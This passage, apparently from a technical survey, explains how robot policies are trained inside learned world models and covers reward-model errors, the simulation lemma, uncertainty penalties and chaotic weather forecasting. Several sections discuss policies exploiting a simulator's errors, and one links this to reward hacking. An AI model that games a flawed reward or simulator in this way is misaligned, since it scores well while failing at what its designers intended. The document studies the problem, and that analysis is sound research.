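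Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a clumsy first grasp earns full credit if the carrot eventually reaches the plate. Over many rollouts this should even out, because helpful actions occur more often in successes. The algorithm maximises the average, over all rollouts and steps, of

min(ρ Â_k, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) Â_k),

where ρ is the ratio from the previous section, the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. This removes the incentive to make a good action more than 28% likelier, or a bad one more than 20% less likely, before collecting new rollouts.

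Unlike Dreamer 4, World-Gymnast does not penalize the policy for moving away from the original. This gives the policy more room to improve on the demonstrations, but also to exploit the video model's mistakes. World-Gymnast also discards any group of eight attempts that all get the same score, since nothing distinguishes them. A policy that always fails learns nothing, so training has to start from a reasonably competent one.

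A rollout needs only one image and an instruction, so new exercises are easy to create, although the image has to resemble the video model's training data. Sharma and colleagues used an image editor to add distracting objects to scenes and wrote new instructions for existing images. They also trained a policy from the first camera image of the scene where it was about to work. In another experiment, which resembled Sutton's Dyna, they ran policies on real robots, collected about 100 recordings per task, and used the recordings to improve the video model before training the policy again.

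### When the reward model is wrong

Suppose GPT-4o marks one of the six failures as a success, perhaps because the gripper hides the plate in the last frames. The table shows how this error changes the advantages. It also includes a case in which all eight attempts fail.

| Group of eight rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Marked as success | Marked as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes, all marked correctly | 0.25 | 0.46 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
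| 2 successes, plus 1 failure marked as a success | 0.375 | 0.52 | +1.21 | −0.72 |
| No successes, but 1 failure marked as a success | 0.125 | 0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |

In the second row, the algorithm reinforces the false success as strongly as the two real ones, which lose a quarter of their advantage. The third row is worse because the algorithm would have discarded the group if the marks had been correct. Instead, a single mistake produces a strong update whose only positive example is a failure. A given rate of false successes therefore does the most harm on tasks that the policy can't yet do.

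Random mistakes partly cancel out over many groups, but systematic ones don't. If GPT-4o regularly counts a carrot lying beside the plate as a success, the policy learns to leave it there, and false successes become more common. Sharma and colleagues take the majority of five verdicts when evaluating policies. If each verdict were independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. But five verdicts from one model on one video are unlikely to be independent.

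Voting does not help when the video is wrong. If the video model makes the carrot jump onto the plate, "success" correctly describes the video, even though a real carrot would not move that way. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both risks and call for careful safety checks before anyone deploys such policies where mistakes are dangerous.

### Pixels, latent states or 3D structure

Hou and colleagues note that a world model can predict images, latent states, physical quantities such as positions, or symbols such as "the lemon is in the bowl". The form of the prediction matters less than which details it may leave out. Dreamer 4 and World-Gymnast both predict compressed codes, but those codes come from networks trained to rebuild images, so they have to preserve nearly everything visible.

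Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a world model should leave out details that nobody can predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper he co-wrote, gives the example of a field of grass. A model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of every blade, and a pixel loss trains it to predict both. Kim and colleagues found that pixel accuracy had almost no relation to the quality of decisions, which supports this concern.

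LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts codes and never has to rebuild the image. V-JEPA 2 hides parts of a video and minimises

‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁,

where x is the video with parts hidden, y is the full video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The loss counts only the hidden parts. Unpredictable details increase the error, so the encoder has a reason to drop them.

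Assran and colleagues first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, including the robot's actions. To choose a movement, the system predicts the code that would result from each candidate and selects the movement whose code is closest to that of a goal image. Guided by images of intermediate goals, robot arms picked up and placed objects this way in two labs that had contributed no training data. This is good evidence for the reply to the circularity objection, since so little of the training data came from robots. Planning in codes is also faster than generating pixels, taking about 16 seconds per action instead of about four minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

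JEPA training can fail through collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same code and makes prediction trivially easy. V-JEPA 2 relies on the slow copy E′ to prevent this. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced it with an explicit penalty:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z).

SIGReg is large when the codes Z do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so it penalizes identical codes. The model trained with it has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. On simple simulated tasks, it planned up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders. *Orca* (2026) describes another successor, Causal-JEPA, which hides whole objects during training so that the model learns how they affect one another.

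The largest successor is RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robots. Half of its loss comes from predictions based on real frames and half from predictions based on its own earlier output, so it learns to keep predicting when its input contains its own errors.

The length of these practice rollouts seems to matter. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, larger models trained with two-step rollouts did not clearly outperform small ones, and often did worse. With ten-step rollouts and sharper images, performance rose predictably with training compute. On a real robot arm, given one goal image and no task-specific training, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The VLA policy π0.5 succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%, though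 it received text instructions instead of an image.

All these JEPA systems use their models for planning. Training a policy inside one is harder because most robot policies take camera images as input, and the models produce only codes. A vision-language model can't score attempts from codes either. RoboJEPA has a decoder that turns codes into video, but only for inspection. The decoder is a generative model that has to fill in three of every four frames, so a policy trained on its output would learn partly from frames the decoder made up.

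This objection applies more to existing policies than to latent models in general. Dreamer 4's policy head takes codes as input, so training doesn't require decoded images. During play, the encoder converts each new frame into codes. A robot policy could use JEPA codes in the same way, but engineers would have to retrain its vision, which might erase some of what the VLA policy learned from images and text.

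A more basic problem is that RoboJEPA makes a single prediction for each action. It is trained to minimise absolute error, so its best prediction is the median outcome. If one number in the code represents whether the lemon slips, and it slips 30% of the time, the model minimises its error by always predicting no slip. A policy trained in this simulator would get no practice at recovering from slips. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but so far researchers have verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

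The remaining option is to store the scene as explicit 3D structure, as traditional simulators do, so that a bowl stays in place when the gripper hides it. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* distinguishes consistency between video frames from consistency in the world they show, and a 3D scene provides much of the second kind automatically. But geometry alone doesn't determine how objects move, so the simulator still needs a physics engine or a learned model, and it has the same problems with friction, cloth and liquids.

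For now, video models are the practical choice for improving an existing VLA policy, while JEPA models look better suited to fast planning. Hou and colleagues caution that the popularity of video models in robotics doesn't show that pixels are the best thing to predict.

### What a simulated second costs

Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, so a second of simulated play takes about one second of GPU time. Minecraft itself runs at a fixed rate of 20 updates a second, which an ordinary home computer can sustain, so the learned version needs much more expensive hardware to match the game's speed.

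Physics engines can run far faster than real time. Figure simulated years of humanoid walking practice in a few hours. If that means two years in three hours, the simulation ran at nearly 6,000 times real time. The comparison with video models is rough because the number of processors is unknown, and a walking simulation may not need to produce camera images, which account for most of a video model's computation.

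The hundred thousand lemon attempts from the previous section, at twenty seconds each, amount to 556 hours of simulated time. At Dreamer 4's speed they would take about 530 GPU-hours, compared with 833 hours on a real arm, including resets. One GPU is not much faster than one robot, although running several rollouts at once may increase its output. The main advantage is that engineers can rent 64 GPUs and finish in about eight hours.

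Building the simulator takes extra compute. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Once a model exists, training a policy can take fairly little compute. World-Gymnast's reinforcement learning, for example, took one to two days on four H200 GPUs. This was practical partly because the team stored and reused intermediate calculations, which made rollouts ten times faster.

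Using a large video model to plan while the robot is moving is much harder. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues tried this with a four-legged robot pushing a cube. Even after they cut generation to one pass, comparing 128 possible futures in real time required at least 16 H200 GPUs. Training a policy in advance means that the heavy computation happens before deployment.

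### A large model for rollouts and a small one for gradients

The policy updates in Dreamer 4 and World-Gymnast use the world model only to generate outcomes. They find better actions by trying many and comparing the results, which is expensive when every attempt requires a large video model. A first-order method extracts more from each rollout by calculating how a slight change in an action would have changed the reward. If s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) and θ stands for the policy's weights, the chain rule gives

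ds_{t+1}/dθ = (∂f/∂s) · ds_t/dθ + (∂f/∂a) · da_t/dθ.

The algorithm traces the reward back through every step to the weights, so it needs the derivatives of the world model f. For a large video model, these take a lot of time and memory to compute. Amigo and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds and 45.6 GB for one starting state and 16 steps. Their training runs 128 rollouts at once, which would require 128 H100s for this calculation alone.

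They therefore divide the work between two models. A large diffusion model, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, generates each next frame. A small latent model encodes that frame and supplies the derivatives ∂f/∂s and ∂f/∂a at that point. The small model never has to produce a long rollout, because it receives a new frame from the large one at every step. It only needs to be accurate about the effect of small changes over a single step, and it keeps training on the large model's rollouts as the policy changes. The small model does the same calculation in 59 milliseconds with 3.6 GB of memory, which is 25 times faster and uses 128 times fewer GPUs.

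The resulting gradients are approximate. Amigo and colleagues compared the direction of these gradients with that of gradients calculated through the large model, for a humanoid robot lifting a box. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement. The paired method scored 0.52, compared with 0.35 when the small model also generated the rollouts. Without continued training, the small model scored 0.08. The large model's gradients also only approximate the real ones, which nobody can measure.

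The approximation was still good enough that training needed much less simulation. In the humanoid task, the paired method trained on 4 million imagined steps, while PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, reached a lower reward after 25 million. At ten steps a second, those are 111 and 694 hours of simulated time. But more efficient learning doesn't make the large model more accurate, and the team's policies did exploit its errors.

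## What theory says about training in an imperfect model

Every learned simulator makes mistakes. The simulation lemma, a theorem that Kearns and Singh published in 2002, bounds how much those mistakes can change a policy's return. The bound is useful over short horizons but too loose to be of much use over long ones, and much of the later theory is about how to avoid this problem.

### From one wrong step to a wrong rollout

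Suppose a grasped lemon really slips 30% of the time, and the world model puts the chance at 29%. To compare them, draw one random number between 0 and 1 and use it for both. The real lemon slips if the number is below 0.30, and the simulated lemon slips if it is below 0.29. The outcomes differ only when the number falls between the two, which happens 1% of the time. Sharing the randomness like this is known as coupling, and it works for any two probability distributions. The lowest achievable chance of disagreement is their total variation distance:

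d = ½ Σ_{s′} |T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)|.

Let d be the largest such distance for any state and action. Suppose a real and an imagined rollout start in the same state, and the policy uses the same random numbers in both. As long as the rollouts agree, the policy takes the same action in each, and the next states match with probability at least 1 − d. The rollouts therefore agree for H steps with probability at least (1 − d)^H. For d = 0.01, this bound is 92% after 8 steps, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200.

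Until the rollouts part, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, they can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − d)^t, which is never more than td. Adding up td over all steps, with discounting, gives the classic bound:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Σ_t γ^t · td = dγ / (1 − γ)².

Because of the square in the denominator, the bound grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. A longer horizon contains more steps at which the model can go wrong, and each mistake can affect more of the steps that follow. With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a maximum possible return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

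Part of this is an artefact of the proof, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out. The term td keeps counting new errors in rollouts that have already parted. After 200 steps it reaches 2, which is impossible for a probability. Adding up the exact expression instead gives

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

| Discount γ | Highest possible return | Classic bound, d = 0.01 | Tight bound, d = 0.01 |
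|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.997 (Dreamer 4's value) | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

This bound is the tightest possible given only d and γ, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly assigns a probability d, at each step, of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. A lemon rolling off the table resembles this case, though the case is much milder if the arm can pick the lemon up again.

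The tight bound can be written in terms of the effective horizon L = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The expected number of errors within that horizon is about x = (L − 1)d. The share of the highest possible return in doubt is x/(1 + x), so one expected error per horizon puts half of it in doubt.

For training, the bound doubles, because the model's estimate may be too low for the policy that is really best and too high for the one that training selects, each by the full amount of the original bound. Under this doubled bound, the selected policy could fall short of the best one by up to 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, and by up to 1.7 out of 10 at γ = 0.9.

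Errors in the reward model add up more slowly than errors in the predicted states, because they don't change which states the rollout visits. An error of 0.01 in every reward changes the return by at most 0.01/(1 − γ). If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 1 out of a maximum return of 100. But a judge that mistakes a failure for a success makes an error of 1 in a single reward.

### Small errors at every step

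Coupling counts any difference between the real and simulated states as a disagreement. If a model places the lemon a tenth of a millimetre off at every step, the states never match exactly, so d = 1 and the bound rules nothing out. For continuous movements, measuring the size of the prediction error makes more sense.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived such a bound for environments without randomness:

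|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_r / (1 − γ) + ε_f · γK_r(1 + K_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γK_f(1 + K_π))].

Here ε_f is the largest error in predicting the next state, and ε_r is the largest error in the reward. K_f is an upper limit on how much one step can magnify a small difference between two situations, and K_r and K_π are the corresponding limits for the reward and the policy.

The bound holds only if γK_f(1 + K_π) is below 1. At γ = 0.99, small differences must grow by no more than about 1% per step, including the effect of the policy's reactions. A lemon balanced on the rim of a bowl violates this condition, and so do chaotic systems such as the weather.

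Timor and colleagues checked the bound on 525 small artificial problems that met its conditions. It held every time, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual error, while in the worst cases the bound was almost equal to the error. Real losses may therefore be much smaller than the theory allows, but an engineer can't tell from the bound alone whether a given model is a typical case or a bad one.

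### Why optimisation seeks out the errors

These bounds depend on the model's largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure for a large video model. Engineers usually measure the average error on held-out recordings instead, but that average can be a very misleading guide to the results of training.

An exact formula for the gap between imagined and real return shows why. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for learning from fixed recordings, state it as

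Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ_{s,a} ρ̂_π(s, a) · G(s, a),

where ρ̂_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s inside the model. G(s, a) measures the model's optimism there. It is the expected value of the next state according to the model, minus its expected value in reality, where "value" means the real return still to come under π.

The weights ρ̂_π come from the policy's imagined rollouts, not from the recordings. Suppose a model is wrong about one situation in a thousand in the recordings, such as a grip on the tip of the lemon, so its average error looks tiny. If the simulated lemon never slips from that grip, training will favour the grip, and the policy will come to use it in every attempt even though it was rare in the recordings.

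The sign of G also matters. Reinforcement learning in the model maximises Ĵ, which is the real return plus the accumulated optimism, and cannot separate the two. The policy tends to avoid behaviour whose return the model underestimates, so the errors that remain are mostly overestimates.

Even unbiased simulator errors can make the chosen policy look better than it is when there are many to choose from. Suppose 100 policies each succeed 60% of the time, and a simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 72.5%, but the policy it belongs to will still succeed only 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 policies, and it directs its search toward those with high estimates.

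### Reversed rankings

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation in terms of how a model ranks policies. A world model T̂ is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

This is a failure of decision accuracy, like that of the simulator in the first section that wrongly rated scooping above gripping.

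They prove that such a pair almost always exists if the set of policies is large enough. The theorem excludes two uninteresting cases, one where every policy earns the same return and one where policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality. The set must also contain an open region, meaning that one can slightly adjust the action probabilities in each state independently of those in other states.

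The proof compares two gradients. At any policy, ∇J gives the direction of adjustment that raises the real return fastest, and ∇Ĵ does the same for the imagined return. If these directions differ, a small step in some direction v raises one return and lowers the other. A small step the opposite way has the reverse effect, so the model ranks the two resulting policies in the wrong order.

The only exception is when the gradients point the same way throughout the region. But each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to show that the two returns would then rank all policies identically, which is one of the excluded cases. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because those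 sets contain open regions too.

The definition is modeled on an earlier one for reward hacking, in which the environment is right but the reward is wrong, so an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote while doing badly at what they wanted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking by keeping the real environment and replacing the reward with the difference between the two policies' visit counts there. π′ scores higher than the other policy under this new reward, just as it did in the faulty model.

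The conversion doesn't work in reverse. If the reward depends only on the action, a policy that always takes the same action earns the same return under any physics, so a wrong reward can misrank such policies in ways that no wrong model can. The practical value of the link is unclear, because one has to know which two policies are misranked before constructing the reward.

The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests. A reversal counts even if the two policies differ by a millionth of a point, and training may never find one. A small step along ∇Ĵ changes the real return in proportion to cos φ, where φ is the angle between ∇Ĵ and the gradient of the real return. Training in the model therefore improves the real policy as long as the angle is below 90°. The danger probably comes later, when the policy has learned most of what the model gets right and further gains come from exploiting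 the model's errors. Occasional tests on the real system would show when to stop.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions. A neural network can't adjust its behaviour independently for every possible image, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the policies that engineers train. But the gradient argument also applies to a network's weights, so reversals are likely with neural networks too.

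### A safe horizon

A more practical question is whether a model can make a large ranking mistake. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model ε-exploitable if both gaps exceed ε, so that reality prefers π by more than ε while the model prefers π′ by more than ε. Using Lobel and Parr's bound, they prove that this cannot happen if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H(ε, d) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)],

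for rewards between 0 and 1. With d = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. If the tolerance is only 0.1, it falls to about 3.7 steps.

A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below √(ε/d). For a fixed tolerance in points of return, a horizon ten times as long requires a model with a hundredth of the error. The requirement is looser if the tolerance grows with the return. For an effective horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10 points out of 100, d has to be about 0.0011, or one error in 890 steps.

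This formula shows how accuracy limits planning, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use, because it requires the worst error across all states and actions, including those that no recording contains. For a model trained on real video, that error is unknown and could well be close to 1.

### Short rollouts from real states

Training can avoid long rollouts even when the task itself is long. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It picks a state the agent has really visited, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and trains on the result. Many such branches, starting from different points, can cover a task of 1,000 steps even if each lasts only a few. Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts also start from recorded moments.

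For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound simplifies to

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − [2/(1 − γ)] · [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) + k ε_m],

where J_branch is the return under the branching scheme, ε_π limits how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the new policy. The first error term arises because the starting states come from an old policy, and it shrinks as branches get longer. The second grows with every step in the model. Lengthening a branch from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee only if

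γ^k ε_π > ε_m.

A model is worth using only if its error (ε_m) is smaller than the change in the policy (ε_π). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, ε_π = 0.10 and ε_m = 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. If ε_m is above 0.10, the best length is zero.

The first version of the analysis by Janner and colleagues always gave zero as the best branch length. It assumed that a model's error rises by twice the change in the policy, so the analysis never favored using the model. They then replaced this pessimistic assumption with a measurement of how the error rises as a policy moves away from the data. The increase became smaller as the training set grew, which justified short branches. But the bound doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the example above, it allows a loss of nearly 2,000 points when the highest possible return is 100. The bound is still useful for showing the tradeoff in choosing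 a branch length.

In tests on simulated robots, MBPO learned to control a four-legged walker in 300,000 real steps, about as well as a leading model-free method did in 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, single-step branched rollouts gave much of the benefit, and lengthening them from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them worked less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

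Janner and colleagues also looked for exploitation in the hopper task and found little sign of it. The policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planning method, reports small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a simulated swinging task, and attributes them to a short horizon and constant replanning. These results show that a policy does not always exploit the errors in a model, but they come from simple bodies with precisely known states and may not carry over to video models.

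*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that short branches can make a policy short-sighted, because the policy learns nothing about rewards beyond the end of the branch. A value estimate at the end of the branch, like the one from Dreamer 4's value head, can account for those later rewards, but the agent then depends on that estimate.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes how this fails. Branches can end in states where training never corrects the value estimates, and the agent may then greatly overestimate its future rewards even with a perfect model. The paper proposes long rollouts that stop when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Longer rollouts rely more on the model and give the final value estimate less weight. At γ = 0.99, that weight falls from 0.95 after 5 steps to 0.13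 after 200. The right length therefore depends on whether the model or the value estimate is less accurate.

### Penalties for uncertainty

MOPO, the method by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, makes unreliable regions unattractive. It subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error at (s, a), measured as total variation distance, and λ = γ/(1 − γ) for rewards between 0 and 1. The formula for the gap between Ĵ and J implies that the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate of the return that model error can cause, so the penalised return J̃(π) is never higher than the real return J(π).

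It follows that, for the trained policy π̂ and any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε_u(π),

where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. The trained policy is thus nearly as good as the best policy that stays where the model is reliable.

The proof requires a severe penalty. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error limit of just 0.01 subtracts 0.99 points per step and wipes out almost the whole reward. The larger problem is that nobody knows u. Yu, Thomas and colleagues proved the theorem for a true upper limit, but in practice they used a heuristic based on the variance that the learned model predicts. A common choice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement is a sensible warning that data are scarce, but it isn't an upper limit, because if no recording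 shows a lemon slipping, the models may all predict that lemons never slip.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. Any unknown combination leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives the lowest reward at every step. The agent can then exploit only the small errors that remain in the known combinations.

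The price appears in their guarantee. Even with unlimited data from the same source, the trained policy can fall short of the best policy by up to

[2R_max / (1 − γ)] · E[γ^τ],

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty per step, and τ is the time at which the best policy first enters the unknown region. The factor in front is the full range of possible returns. At γ = 0.99, if the best policy leaves the known region after 10 steps, the guarantee permits a loss of 90% of that range. If it leaves after 500 steps, the loss is at most 0.7%.

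Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from fixed data can have a much better worst-case guarantee. This is a mathematical version of the circularity objection from the second section. A penalty can keep an agent from relying on false predictions about situations outside the data, but accurate predictions there require either data that covers those situations or a model that generalises correctly to them.

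In practice, pessimism worked well on the standard tests of the time. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. Such penalties remain a standard tool, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies one to real robots.

### Being right only about what matters

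The simulation lemma weights all model errors equally, but many errors are harmless. Suppose a tossed lemon lands in the bowl 70% of the time and to the left of it 30% of the time, and only landing in the bowl is rewarded. Model A predicts the correct success rate but puts all the misses to the right of the bowl. Model B puts them to the left but predicts that 40% of tosses miss. Model A's total variation error is 0.3 and Model B's is 0.1, but only Model A predicts the correct return.

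Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state. The Bellman operator computes what a state is worth one step earlier, under policy π:

(B_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if the calculation gives the same result with either model for every policy in Π and every function in V. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains the success of MuZero, a program that learned board games and Atari games. Its model was trained to predict rewards, values and good moves, and did not have to predict the screen.

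In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 independent numbers. Requiring the model to match reality for 4 suitably different policies and 10 value functions leaves up to 36,000 of those numbers unconstrained, so the model can be wrong about most of the details. This also supports the case for latent models that leave out details such as blades of grass.

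Grimm and colleagues prove that as a model has to match the environment on more policies and functions, the set of equivalent models shrinks until only the perfect one is left. In the example, this happens with 4 policies and 100 independent functions. Model A's error was harmless for a single toss, but if the arm has to pick up the lemon after a miss, the error will make it reach to the wrong side.

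Value equivalence is harder to apply to general-purpose simulators, because the more tasks an agent has to learn, the fewer aspects of the environment the model can ignore. Training also keeps producing new policies with new value functions, and a model fitted to the old value functions may make errors that matter for the new policies. Value equivalence therefore seems most promising for a fixed task where the agent can keep collecting real experience.

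### What a general agent must know about its world

A different line of theory asks whether an agent could do without a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general one cannot. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From its choices alone, one can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

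√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof works by offering the agent bets. To find how often a grasped lemon slips, for example, one can give the agent the goal of grasping the lemon n times and seeing either at most k slips or more than k. Each option requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which it chose. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. As k varies, the agent's choice switches near the typical number of slips, and dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of P.

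Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, which can act perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state, and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough.

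The theorem implies that a general agent can't avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, because any agent that general must have learned an accurate model. It doesn't imply that such a model is easy to learn, and an agent might need years of practice to acquire one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

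The guaranteed model can also be rough. If the lemon slips 30% of the time and the agent handles sequences of 101 goals with δ = 0.1, the estimate is only guaranteed to be within 7 percentage points of the true rate. Getting within 1 point requires sequences of about 4,700 goals. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the possible error at 101 goals is nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents, which are among the things a robot's training simulator most needs to get right.

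## Chaotic systems and the record of learned weather models

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they change the outcome, so even a nearly perfect simulator cannot predict the exact course of events for long. The atmosphere is the best-known example, and learned weather models have the longest public record of any learned simulators. They forecast well despite the chaos, but they have trouble with events outside their training data.

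### How small errors grow

In the simplest kind of chaos, a small starting error ε_0 grows on average as

ε(t) = ε_0 e^{Lt},

where L is the growth rate, or leading Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E, it lasts for a time

t* = ln(E/ε_0) / L.

Halving the starting error always extends the forecast by ln 2 / L, the time an error takes to double. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared pairs of similar weather patterns from past records and estimated that very small errors double in about 2.5 days, which makes L about 0.28 per day. If the winds at the start of a forecast are off by 0.1 metres per second, and the forecast is useless once they are off by 6.4, the forecast lasts for six doublings, or 15 days. Measuring the winds twice as accurately extends it to 17.5 days, and a 30-day forecast needs measurements 64 times as accurate as the original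 ones.

In the real atmosphere, tiny errors grow faster than larger ones. They start in small, fast processes such as thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the simpler kind of chaos. It means that each halving of the error adds less forecast time than the one before. If each halving added half as much time as the previous one, the gains would be 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … days, and they would never total more than five days.

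### Why an agent can do without the exact course

A simulator for training agents mostly needs to generate plausible sequences of events with the right probabilities, because the expected return is an average over possible outcomes. It can be wrong about individual cases as long as the probabilities are right for each situation and action, including for rare outcomes that do a lot of damage.

Weather forecasters face the same problem and respond with ensembles, sets of 50 or more forecasts that differ in their starting conditions or random numbers. Each day's weather happens only once, so checking the proportions takes a special score. A common one is the continuous ranked probability score,

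CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is what happened, and X and X′ are independent draws from the ensemble. Lower is better. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass 100 km east or 100 km west of a city. An ensemble split evenly between the two paths scores 100 − 50 = 50 whichever way the storm goes. A single forecast of the average path, straight over the city, scores 100. Always forecasting the eastern path also scores 100 on average, so the score rewards a model for representing the uncertainty correctly.

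### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, has argued since the 1980s that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting their exact future takes about as much computation as the systems themselves perform. His standard example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule is simple, but the middle cell's sequence of colours looks random, and Wolfram argues that finding its colour after a million steps requires computing every step.

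If a system is computationally irreducible, no simulator of it can be exact and also use much less computation than the system does. An approximate simulator can still be good enough, depending on the task. Coin flips are useless for predicting the next colour of Rule 30's middle cell, but they get the share of black cells about right. With a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so that a tiny change to the input changes the whole output, an agent that needs the actual output gains nothing from knowing that about half the bits are usually ones. A learned simulator of a kitchen or the atmosphere therefore has to be tested, because irreducibility alone doesn't determine whether it will be useful.

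### How good learned forecasts have become

Most learned weather models take the current state of the atmosphere and predict its state 6 to 24 hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of 10 to 40 steps. The models learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

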